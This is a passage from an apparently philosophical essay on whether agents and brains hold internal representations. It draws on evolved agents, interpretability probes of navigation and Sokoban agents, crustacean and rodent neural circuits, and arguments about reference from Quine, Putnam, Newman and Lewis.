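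Critics of Brooks often reply that his methods don't work for "representation-hungry" problems, which require information about the past or about things the sensors don't currently show. The antenna and the tentacle complicate this reply because both creatures depend on the past but can sense a record of it outside the controller.

### An agent that tells circles from diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Randall Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent whose internal network is complex enough to make the question harder. The agent moves left or right while an object falls from above, and it must end up under circles and away from diamonds. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger signal when the object is closer. Seven sensory neurons feed five interconnected interneurons, which drive two motor neurons.

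Beer set the connection strengths by artificial evolution, repeatedly keeping and varying the controllers that scored best. The score depended only on the final horizontal distance between agent and object. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It centres any object in its view, then moves back and forth beneath it. These swings shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but if it is a diamond, the agent eventually swings away and doesn't return. It tells the two shapes apart mainly by their width.

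When Beer stopped objects in mid-air, the agent's response depended on their distance. At 75 units it centred circles and avoided diamonds, as it should, but at 50 units it did the opposite. This error does no harm in a normal trial because the agent has already moved under the object or away from it by the time it is that close. Beer also swapped circles for diamonds at different moments during the fall. The agent seemed to commit to catching or avoiding, then become undecided again, several times before the end. The network alone therefore has no fixed response to circles, and the correct response depends on the object's fall and the agent's own movements.

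Beer traced how the agent stops under a circle. On certain trials, one interneuron drives the last sweep to the right until a second becomes active and suppresses the first. He predicted that cutting the connection between the two at that moment would make the agent overshoot. The agent did overshoot, and it went on to avoid the circles.

This shows what the connection does, but Beer denies that the interneurons represent the object. He found no detectors for circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. His claim is about the role of the activity, not whether it carries information. The agent ends up in different places for wide and narrow objects, so at least its motor activity must differ with width at some point, and a decoder could probably recover some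 information about width from it.

Beer examined only the best agent from a series of runs, and said it remained to be seen whether other agents solved the task in the same way. He also accepted that the task may not be representation-hungry enough, since the object is always in view. *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Andy Clark's commentary on Beer's paper, nevertheless notes that such behaviour seems at first to suit more traditional explanations, which divide a problem into parts.

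In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015), Beer and Paul Williams studied an evolved agent that sees two circles fall one after the other. The agent must catch the second circle if it is smaller than the first and avoid it if it is larger, so some trace of the first circle's size must remain in the agent or its position. They used information theory to follow information about the two sizes through the system until it combined into a choice. They also used dynamical systems theory to describe how the system's possible paths separate into catching and avoiding. Both descriptions fit the agent, so an agent's states can carry information about past objects even when a dynamical account fully describes how those states change over time.

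### Scoring how much an agent represents

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a way to measure representation in such agents. They count information about the environment that is in the agent's internal states but not in its current sensor readings. If *E* is the state of the environment, *M* the internal state and *S* the reading, the score is

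*I*(*E*; *M* | *S*) = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*),

where *H* is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the environment for someone who knows only the reading, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the internal state.

On a normal lap of the lamp loop, a lit reading identifies the cell and a dark reading leaves three equally likely cells, so the average uncertainty about the cell is ¾ × log₂3, or 1.19 bits. Q's and R's states remove all of this uncertainty. P's bit does not distinguish cell 1 from cell 3, which leaves half a bit on average. The table gives these scores, along with the scores for a coarser description of the environment that distinguishes only cell 2 from the rest.

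| Controller | Which cell is it? | Is it cell 2? |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Q | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| R | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| None (antenna) | 0 | 0 |

The scores depend on how the experimenter describes the environment. They also count information that the controller never uses. Q scores as high as R because "rest" and a dark reading together identify cell 3, although nothing in Q uses this information. The robot with the antenna performs as well as the others but scores zero because its memory is in its readings.

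Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fall diagonally, and the agent has two sensors on each side of a blind gap. Only three of the eight possible readings identify a block's size, and the agent needs at least two readings to work out which way a block is moving. The controllers were either neural networks or "Markov brains", which are networks of logic gates that read and write binary units. Each controller had ten hidden units, and each type evolved in 200 separate runs of 10,000 generations.

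Average scores rose during evolution for both types. Eighteen Markov brains reached a perfect score, while the best neural network made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher representation scores tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the neural networks showed no significant correlation (−0.10). As the Markov brains evolved, their actions also became less predictable from the preceding reading, which suggests that internal states increasingly guided those actions.

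Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks struggle to store facts about the environment. The measurement may also contribute to the difference. Before calculating the score, they reduced each hidden unit's graded value to 0 or 1 according to its sign. They argue that this introduces no bias, but they assume that the values are divided finely. Merging many values into two can only lose information about the environment, so a network that used small differences in activity could receive too low a score.

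*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) later compared Markov brains, plain recurrent networks and LSTMs (a type of gated recurrent network) evolved on a similar task. The 400 runs of each type produced 154 Markov brains, 130 plain networks and 64 LSTMs that handled all 64 starting conditions correctly. For these agents, the researchers calculated how much each hidden unit represented about a block's size, direction and location.

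In Markov brains, information about each feature was concentrated in a few units. In the other two types, it was "smeared" across many units, most of all in the plain networks. Hintze and colleagues measure smearing within a unit by taking every pair of features, comparing how many bits of information the unit has about each, and adding up the smaller values. A unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, while a unit that represents only one feature gets zero.

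These agents act on their environment and all have perfect scores, yet their encodings differ by controller type, as they did among the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained. However, the measure is applied to one unit at a time, so it can miss information that units carry jointly. For example, if two units agree when the block is large and disagree when it is small, each alone may carry no information about size. Hintze and colleagues also report that smearing makes a controller vulnerable to noise. But the three types differ in other ways, including whether their units are binary or graded, so a comparison between types can't by itself show that smearing is the cause.

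### A model that makes control simpler

The experiments so far concern agents that have already acquired their behaviour. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) argue from simulations of agents on a racetrack that acquiring a behaviour may take more internal machinery than carrying it out. Each agent has two sensors that detect walls and one that registers contact. It can move forward quickly or slowly, or turn left or right. If it touches a wall, it gets stuck until it turns away. Its controller has two binary nodes.

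All the agents use predictions of their next reading to improve their behaviour. Some receive accurate predictions from the program, which records how often each reading has followed each combination of reading and action. Others have to learn an internal model that makes the predictions.

Langer and Ay measured how much the nodes influenced each other over time. They multiplied that measure by measures of how strongly the readings affected the nodes and the nodes affected the actions, so the product is near zero if any of these influences is weak. They also measured *I*(*S′*; *S* | *A*), the information that the present reading *S* gives about the next reading *S′* when the action *A* is known. They call this quantity morphological computation and interpret it as the contribution of the body and environment.

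In successful agents that received their predictions, the nodes had almost no influence on the actions. Cutting the connections between the nodes also made little difference to such agents, which were free of the walls for an average of 33.69% of the time without the connections and 33.83% with them. Langer and Ay then varied the quality of the predictions by ending the recording after between 50 and 20,000 steps. As the recordings got longer, morphological computation rose and the controller's contribution fell.

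The connections mattered much more for agents that had to learn a model. These agents were free of the walls 15.21% of the time with the connections and 8.01% without them, compared with 7.95% for agents that moved at random. In the most successful third of the agents with the connections, the nodes' influence on each other rose for the first 400 steps and then fell sharply.

Langer and Ay conclude that learning requires a complex controller, and that a good model then allows the agent to rely more on its body and environment. Cutting connections gave good evidence for the first claim, at least in agents with only two nodes. The evidence for the second is less direct, because the experiment that varied prediction quality used agents that were given predictions rather than learning to make them. The evidence from learned models is that control became simpler over time in the more successful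 agents. Even these agents could be stuck most of the time, since the threshold for success was being free for 16.8% of the steps. Still, the agents given accurate predictions show that a model can help an agent find a behaviour that afterwards needs little more than the current readings.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Other researchers have started with agents that perform well and searched the agents' memories for a model that nobody built in. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to reach a given position in simulated indoor spaces. The agents sensed only their own movement, and their controller was a general-purpose recurrent network with no component designed for mapping. They still reached about 95% of their targets in buildings they had never visited, often by following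 walls, and they used roughly the last 1,000 steps of experience.

To find out what an agent remembered after a journey, Wijmans and colleagues copied its memory into a second agent, which they trained to repeat the journey or return to the start. The second agent took shorter routes than the first, leaving out detours. The researchers also trained a separate network to reconstruct a floor plan from the first agent's memory, and it recovered much of the layout around the route. The memory kept less information about excursions that had led nowhere.

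The copied memory shows that the first agent had stored enough about the building for a second agent to plan a better route. It doesn't show that the first agent used this information in the same way, because the second agent learned its own way of reading the memory. The floor plan is less directly connected to the agent's behaviour. Its form comes partly from the decoder, which learned to produce floor plans. The decoder might draw much the same plan from a memory that held a list of collisions and their positions.

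A more direct test would be to change the memory so that the decoded plan showed a wall across an open corridor. If the original agent then took a detour, that would be evidence that it used the part of its memory from which the wall is decoded. If it walked on, the decoder might have found information that the agent stores but does not use, like that about the lamp in Q's "rest".

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

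Thomas Bush and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible. The agent learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in procedure for trying out moves in advance. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for every square, and the network updates it several times before each move.

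Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which make predictions from weighted sums of the numbers in the network's memory. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Together the predictions formed a route for the agent and for each box. As the network updated its memory, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent also solved more puzzles when it was given extra updates before its first move.

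The experimenters then built puzzles with a long route and a short one, which the agent would normally take. They altered the numbers for certain squares along the directions the probes had identified, so that the decoded plan followed the long route, and the agent usually took it. Because the experimenters changed the supposed plan and correctly predicted the new behaviour, this is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the plan than decoding alone would be.

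Adding numbers to a network's memory can put it into states that never occur in normal play, and its behaviour in those states may be a poor guide to how it usually works. The result also concerns only one kind of controller, so it doesn't prove that every good Sokoban player must plan this way. The designers gave the memory the layout of the board, so training only had to discover what to store at each square. A controller without a separate list of numbers for each square would have to encode the same directions differently, if it encoded them at all.

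## Evidence from nervous systems

An experimenter can read and change every number in a Sokoban agent's memory. In an animal, researchers usually record only a small sample of the neurons and cannot set the initial connections. But biologists can compare many individuals of a species that behave the same way and check whether their internals are also the same. They can do this most completely in the smallest circuits.

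### One rhythm from many circuits

Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit, the pyloric network, that drives part of the stomach. Its neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, starting with a pacemaker group (the AB and PD neurons), followed by the LP neuron and then the PY group. The synapses between these groups are all inhibitory, and LP and PY fire as they rebound from inhibition.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different densities of ion channels, the pores that carry current across a cell's membrane. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths, from zero up to a strength that almost fixes the receiving cell's voltage, and the three synapses onto PY had six. They simulated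 all 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 combinations.

About 20% of the circuits burst in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' mean. In total, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of all the circuits.

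The circuits that produced a normal rhythm included all 150 combinations of model neurons and, for six of the seven synapses, every strength tested. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in the animal. Even among the 633 circuits that came within 10% of one chosen circuit on all 15 features, most synapses covered the full range of strengths.

The settings matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed, and circuits with identical synapses but different neurons could produce very different rhythms. The rhythm requires a suitable combination of settings, and most settings have no correct value independent of the others. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason to expect this: a circuit has many more adjustable parameters than its output has features, so many combinations of settings must produce the same output. These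 circuits differ at the level of wiring and channels, but their activity is nearly the same, so the result doesn't show that two animals encode anything differently.

A simulation shows which circuits could work, but real animals might use only a few of them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how real circuits are built. Measurements in crabs have since addressed part of this concern. In *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, Goaillard and colleagues (2009) recorded the rhythm in 69 crabs. The period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each burst began and ended at a consistent fraction of the cycle, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 cycles.

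In 22 dissected nervous systems, the strengths of two inhibitory inputs to LP, one from the AB neuron and one from the PD neurons, had standard deviations of 32.5% and 40.5% of their means. Crabs with a strong AB input tended to have a weak PD input, so the combined input varied by only 18.9%, compared with about 26% if the two had varied independently. Some of the variation still affected the output. LP began to fire later in the cycle in crabs with a stronger PD input (a correlation of 0.77).

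It is less certain how far crabs adjust a neuron's own currents to suit its synapses. Goaillard and colleagues found that the PD input was stronger in crabs whose LP neuron had a larger current activated by a neuropeptide (a chemical messenger). But *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (Anwar, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) found no linear correlations between LP's synaptic input and its voltage-gated currents. Part of the consistency may come from outside the circuit. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, cutting the circuit off from the rest of the nervous system made burst timing vary more between animals, and applying neuropeptides usually made it vary less.

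Unusual conditions reveal hidden differences, as longer loops did for P and Q. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many parameters of these circuits vary two- to sixfold between animals. All the crabs cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but their differences show when conditions are extreme enough to make the rhythm fail. In *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature*, blocking a single current also had quite different effects in different crabs.

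More recent modelling suggests that some parameters are freer than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) used 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but different parameters. These circuits tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the neurons' own conductances. The pattern of variation may differ in other species. In *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* (2019), Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues used recordings of the heartbeat circuit in six leeches. They propose that individual differences in output come mainly from the synapses, and that the conductances of each type of neuron need not vary at all.

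### Rats that solve one task in different ways

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared individual rats on a task that, unlike producing the pyloric rhythm, requires a decision about the outside world. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of rapid sound pulses, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials they had to turn towards the side that had played more pulses. In others they had to ignore location and turn right if there were more high pulses than low ones, so the same sounds could require opposite turns in different blocks.

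The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven trained rats. As the sounds played, the part of the activity that predicted the rat's choice moved along a nearly straight line, the choice axis, which pointed in almost the same direction in both kinds of block. Pagan and colleagues treat this axis as a line of stable states, like the lines of fixed points in networks trained to keep a running total. A pulse pushes the activity by a vector **i**, perhaps off the line, and the activity then settles back onto it at a new position. The net movement along the line is the dot product **s** · **i**, where the "selection vector" **s** summarises how the circuit's internal connections turn a push into that movement.

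To solve the task, **s** · **i** must be larger for a feature when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference splits into three terms:

Δ(**s** · **i**) = **s̄** · Δ**i**∥ + **s̄** · Δ**i**⊥ + Δ**s** · **ī**

Here Δ means relevant minus irrelevant, a bar means the average of the two, and ∥ and ⊥ mark the parts of the input change parallel and perpendicular to the choice axis. In *direct input modulation*, a relevant pulse immediately pushes the activity further along the axis. In *indirect input modulation*, context changes only the perpendicular part of the push, which the circuit later converts into movement along the axis. In *selection vector modulation*, the push is the same in both contexts, but the circuit converts it differently. Any network that solves the task with a fixed choice axis uses some mixture of the three, to the extent that linear approximations to its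 dynamics hold.

A two-variable system shows how they could be told apart. Let *x*₁ be the position on the choice axis and *x*₂ the activity off it. At each step, *x*₂ loses half its value, which is added to *x*₁. Adding 1 to either variable therefore eventually raises *x*₁ by 1, so **s** = (1, 1). If context removes the link from *x*₂ to *x*₁, then **s** = (1, 0). The last column of the table gives the difference in *x*₁ between a relevant and an irrelevant pulse after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps.

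| Mechanism | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse | Difference in *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Selection vector modulation | (0, 1) | (0, 1), link cut | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |

(The zero inputs are a simplification. In the rats, irrelevant pulses still affected frontal activity.)

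Pagan and colleagues estimated this difference over time from the recordings and measured its slope. A flat line indicates mostly direct modulation, and a rising line indicates one or both of the others. The method can't separate those two. This limitation matters because a change in the input could originate in sensory areas, whereas a change in **s** has to occur in the decision-making region.

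The slopes differed widely between rats that all performed well, and between location and pitch within the same rat. Some of this spread could be sampling error, since the number of recorded neurons ranged from 54 in one rat to 2,047 in another. But the slopes also predicted behaviour. If the difference between relevant and irrelevant pulses takes time to develop, a pulse just before the decision should count about equally in both contexts, while with direct modulation the timing should not matter. The researchers measured the neural slope from pulses in the first half of the sound and a behavioural slope from pulses in the second half. The correlation was −0.73, negative as the theory predicts, and sampling error in the neural data would not produce it. The correlation also means that the rats weigh the same evidence differently, so their solutions are not recodings of one another.

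When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task, most solutions relied heavily on selection vector modulation. They then built networks by hand with every mixture of the three mechanisms, and these also solved the task. Training had therefore sampled only a limited part of the possible solutions, and a narrower range than the rats' recordings suggest. Architecture also restricts the range. For example, a network whose recurrent weight matrix has rank one cannot use selection vector modulation. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) study the same problem with low-rank networks in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*.

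### Codes that change over weeks

An animal's internal states can also change while its task stays the same. In what neuroscientists call representational drift, different neurons come to respond to the same thing over days or weeks. Place cells, for example, are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues (2013) followed these cells in mice that kept returning to a familiar environment. The sets of cells that represented the environment on any two days overlapped by only about 15–25%. The cells in the overlap kept their preferred locations, which was enough to work out where the mouse was.

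Other regions show less stability. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify odours from neural activity in mice. After 32 days the same classifier performed close to chance. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift. The mice may still have recognised the odours, because the brain regions that receive this activity may have adapted to the new patterns or may rely on other signals.

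Suppose a population of neurons encodes two quantities along two perpendicular axes, and both axes rotate by one degree a day. The distances between activity patterns stay the same, but the output of a downstream neuron with fixed weights changes. If that output initially equaled the first quantity, after 30 days it would equal 0.87 times the first plus or minus 0.5 times the second, depending on the direction of rotation. After 90 days it would depend only on the second. The downstream neuron would have to adapt by rotating its weights with the axes to keep its output dependent only on the first quantity.

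This is one of the main explanations of how behaviour survives drift. Another is that much of the change occurs in directions that don't affect downstream neurons, like the unused third number in the enlarged linear controllers. A third is redundancy, in which enough cells stay stable at any time to carry the information, as in Ziv and colleagues' mice. Synapses form and disappear continually and animals keep learning, so the code may drift because a circuit moves among solutions that work equally well. Part of the measured change may also come from small, unrecorded shifts in posture, attention or movement. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

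### What different animals share

The evidence so far favours variety, but recordings from the motor cortex show a good deal of agreement. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (Safaie et al., 2023) compared monkeys with other monkeys, and mice with other mice. Individual neurons cannot be matched between one monkey and another, so the researchers reduced each recording to its few dominant patterns of activity, whose changes over time they call latent dynamics.

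The reduced recordings still can't be compared directly, because each has its own axes. Safaie and colleagues matched the two recordings trial by trial, with equal numbers of trials to each target. They then aligned the recordings with canonical correlation analysis, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used on trained networks, and averaged the four highest correlations. After alignment, the dynamics were similar across animals, both during movement and during preparation to move. A decoder trained on one animal could also predict the movements of another.

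*Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* describes such a match between two monkeys reaching outwards from a central point. In both brains, the path of activity for a reach at 0° was closer to the path for 45° than to the path for 180°. The relations among the movements were the same, although the neurons were different.

The score after alignment ignores linear recodings, so "preserved" means preserved up to such a recoding. Alignment can also create agreement when there are too few data. With four targets, one averaged pattern for each, and three numbers per pattern, two animals will generally align perfectly whatever their neurons do, because three adjustable directions are enough to fit any differences among four points. To guard against this, Safaie and colleagues obtained an upper reference value by comparing different trials from the same session,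 and a lower one by shuffling the targets and taking the activity from random times.

Shared latent dynamics are compatible with the variation found elsewhere. Crabs with different synapses produce nearly the same rhythm, and a neural code that rotates preserves the distances between its activity patterns. The behaviour itself should also produce some agreement, since any two neural populations that track the speed of similar arm movements will correlate. The similarity during preparation is more informative because the arm is not yet moving, although the animals are preparing for the same targets.

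Shared dynamics do not imply a shared mechanism. The averaged activity of Pagan and colleagues' hand-built networks resembled the rats' whichever mechanism the networks used, and only the response to individual pulses distinguished them. The same caution applies when researchers compare trained networks with animals by the similarity of their dynamics, as *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* does with monkeys.

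### Whether neuroscientists observe representations

All these studies describe neural activity as representing something, and philosophers disagree about whether the recordings justify that description. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that they do. They say representations began as theoretical posits, as neurons did, but experimenters now routinely observe and manipulate them. They give three criteria for a sensory representation: the signal carries information about an external state, a range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar states, and the system uses the signals to guide behaviour. For a motor representation, the signals must instead correlate with future states, map systematically onto them, and cause the movements that bring those states about.

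Neuroscientists have strong evidence that many signals meet these criteria. They record neural activity to test whether a signal carries information, and they stimulate or silence neurons to test whether the brain uses it. For example, Pagan and colleagues found that silencing a frontal region of the brain made rats less accurate.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, goes further and argues that any system that behaves adaptively must contain internal states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world. His reason is that no system could learn a separate response to every possible input. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images of that size has about 3.7 million digits. An adaptive system therefore has to exploit regularities in the world, and Poldrack thinks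 that artificial networks recognise objects well because their architecture suits those regularities.

This is a good argument against lookup tables in a rich environment, much like the argument from storage limits about very general agents. It is weaker for small tasks, where a robot with an antenna needs no internal state. It also shows only that a successful system's states must relate systematically to the world. P's bit is related to the world in this way, but that doesn't settle what the bit means.

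Poldrack himself accepts that correlation does not settle what a cell or region does, as with the edge-responsive cells of the visual cortex. Experimenters narrow the options by breaking the stimulus into parts. This has been harder for the "fusiform face area", a region of the temporal lobe that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found that it also responds when car experts look at cars and birdwatchers look at birds, so it may serve expert recognition in general, with faces as the most common case.

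Decoding doesn't settle whether the region represents faces or expertise. James Haxby and colleagues could use activity in the same region to distinguish cats, scissors and chairs, so decoding would add more candidates. Statistical models that test many features at once can show which feature best accounts for a neuron's activity. But as Poldrack says, they can compare only the features researchers included, and the right one may be missing.

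Causal evidence rules out more. If stimulating a group of cells changes what an animal does, the signal is more than a by-product, but the effect may fit several contents equally well. Suppose an experimenter forces controller Q into the state "lamp two steps back" just before it receives a dark reading. Q beeps, as it would if the state meant "this is cell 2", "two steps since the lamp" or "beep now". On normal laps this state carries information about the robot's position and also causes a beep, so it seems to satisfy both the sensory and the motor criteria.

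Thomson and Piccinini can explain how a sensory state can be wrong, because their definition of content includes more than their experimental criteria. They define a sensory state as representing that *P* if the system has the function of producing it so that it carries the information that *P* and can guide behaviour towards *P*. The state can be wrong because the system sometimes fails to perform this function. But a recording measures what a signal correlates with and what it causes, which doesn't directly reveal a function. Researchers have to infer the function from how the system evolved or learned, and that inference may leave several candidates, as in the long dispute over the frog's fly-detecting cells.

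The comparison with neurons is weakest on the question of content. Thomson and Piccinini note that physiologists relied on Ohm's law to record nerve impulses, and that the law had been established independently of disputes about nerves. The same is true of the electrodes and lasers used to study neural signals. But the theory used to assign content to a signal from its causes and effects is itself what the philosophers dispute. Experiments can therefore establish that an animal has internal states that track its surroundings and guide its behaviour, which is serious evidence against anyone who denies they exist. Whether experiments also establish that these states have content depends on whether the theory is right.

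Similar dynamics don't identify the content either. The study of premotor cortex compared monkeys' neural activity when they handled four objects with their neural activity when they watched someone else do so. The two occupied different subspaces, but their dynamics were similar after alignment. If the first is a command to grasp and the second is a perception of someone else's grasp, they have different kinds of content, because an action can fulfil a command, while a perception can be true or false. The relations among the four objects are similar in both, so those relations alone can't determine which kind of content the activity has.

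## Arguments that structure alone does not fix reference

The premotor recordings are one case in which similar relations leave content open. Three older arguments, two about language and one about scientific knowledge, make the point more generally by replacing one set of referents with another and showing that the pattern of relations still fits. Many philosophers explain the content of internal states by structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among external things. If many different sets of things fit the same states equally well, the correspondence can't determine which of them the states are about.

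### Rabbits and cherries

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". Quine argued that nothing requires the linguist to translate this as "rabbit", even though that is the obvious translation.

1. The evidence for what "gavagai" refers to is how speakers use it, including when they agree to it and when they don't.
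2. A whole rabbit is present exactly when an undetached rabbit part is present, so speakers would agree to "gavagai" in the same situations on either translation.
3. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one. But if the word for "same" means "part of the same animal as", the answer fits rabbit parts too.
4. Therefore all the evidence of use fits both translations.
5. If only use determines reference, there is no fact about which translation is right.

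Someone who thinks that reference depends on more than use can accept the fourth step and reject the conclusion.

Quine later gave a more general version of the argument, using proxy functions. A proxy function replaces every object with another, such as the region of space it occupies, and reinterprets every predicate to match. "The rabbit is white" is then about a region, and is true if that region contains something white. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument.

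Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), used permutations, rearrangements that replace each object with an object and leave none out.

1. Start with an interpretation on which every name refers to an object, every predicate applies to certain objects, and every sentence is true or false.
2. Choose any permutation. Let each name refer to the replacement of its old referent, and each predicate apply to the replacements of the objects it applied to before. Treat relations in the same way.
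3. An object has the old property exactly when its replacement has the new one, so simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences with "all" and "some" keep theirs because the permutation leaves no object out.
4. Therefore two interpretations with different referents make exactly the same sentences true.
5. If reference only has to give sentences the right truth values, both interpretations are correct.

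If the permutation exchanges every cat with a cherry, for example, "Tibbles is a cat" becomes a true sentence about a cherry. A reinterpretation can even preserve truth values in circumstances that never arise. Under one such reinterpretation, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees whenever a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual referents. If no cat is on a mat, the words refer to things that make "a cat is on a mat" false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same possible circumstances as before.

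According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam didn't accept that reference is so indeterminate. He meant the result to discredit metaphysical realism, which implies that even an ideal theory might be false. He considered constraints on reference, including sentences that any acceptable interpretation must make true. But as Jody Azzouni points out, such sentences alone can do little to fix reference.

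One reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam objected that this is just more theory. "Cats cause uses of the word 'cat'" is another sentence, and a permutation can keep it true by reinterpreting "cause". Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that a causal constraint requires the referents actually to stand in the causal relation, not just that a sentence about causation be true. A sceptic can keep asking what the words of this answer refer to, but the answer may still be correct. This defence is even stronger for a simple controller, which has no theory of its own reference for a sceptic to reinterpret.

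Accepting the causal reply means giving up the idea that structure is enough, and the reply doesn't cover every case. Lewis thought causal theories of reference often work but descriptions sometimes do better. He preferred to treat "whatever causes my uses of this word in such a way" as one description among others. That made causation part of the theory again, so he needed a different constraint.

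### Any structure from enough things

The mathematician Max Newman had already made a similar argument against Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. For example, we could infer from the pitches we hear that the stimuli form a series in some respect, but not in which respect. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners are. In one of Newman's examples, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the other pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle have the same structure if neighbouring dots stand for acquaintances.

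1. On Russell's view, we know only that some relation gives the things in the world a certain structure.
2. On Russell's definition of a relation, any set of pairs defines one.
3. Take any collection with the right number of members, and assign each member a place in the structure. Count two members as related whenever the structure connects their places.
4. Therefore some relation gives that collection the structure, whatever its members are.
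5. To know only that such a relation exists is to know nothing about the members except how many there are.

By this method, Paris, a teaspoon, the Moon and the number seven form a loop of four. *Is Structure Not Enough*, a paper on structural realism (the view that science tells us about the structure of the world), explains that Russell's view therefore implies that observation could discover only how many things there are.

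Newman insisted that, despite his argument, a claim about structure can be important if it concerns a definite relation. The theorems about robots concern such a relation, namely which state follows which under a given command, so pairing the robot's states with an arbitrary list would not prove them.

A defender of Russell could count only real relations and exclude those made up by listing pairs. Newman thought this defence would eventually have to separate important relations from trivial ones, a distinction he considered much less tenable. Lewis, who credited Newman with anticipating Putnam, adopted a distinction of this kind. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he proposed that things and classes with boundaries in nature are more eligible as referents than miscellaneous ones. Eligibility comes in degrees, so even a poor candidate can be referred to, as Lewis did with a combination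 of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. On his view, the best interpretation balances the eligibility of the referents against making people's theories true.

This explains why "cat" doesn't refer to cherries in some circumstances and cats in others. But it requires accepting that objective similarities and differences rank possible referents, whether or not anyone's thought or language distinguishes them. The ranking also can't determine which of several equally natural candidates is the referent.

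### A loop without a lamp

These arguments apply to internal maps as well as to words. Take controller R and remove the lamp from its loop, so that every reading is dark. The four pairings of R's numbers with the cells that preserve their order, each a rotation of the others, now fit equally well, and the number 2 could go with any cell. (If a map records only which cells are neighbours, as Newman's example records only who knows whom, four reflections also fit.)

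The causal reply would treat the pairing between each number and the cell R actually enters at that number as special, but on a dark loop this pairing depends on where someone put the robot down. Suppose a wheel slips once and R spends an extra moment in a cell. Its count then stays one ahead. Either R is now permanently mistaken about where it is, or its numbers now refer to different cells, and the order of the numbers is consistent with both descriptions.

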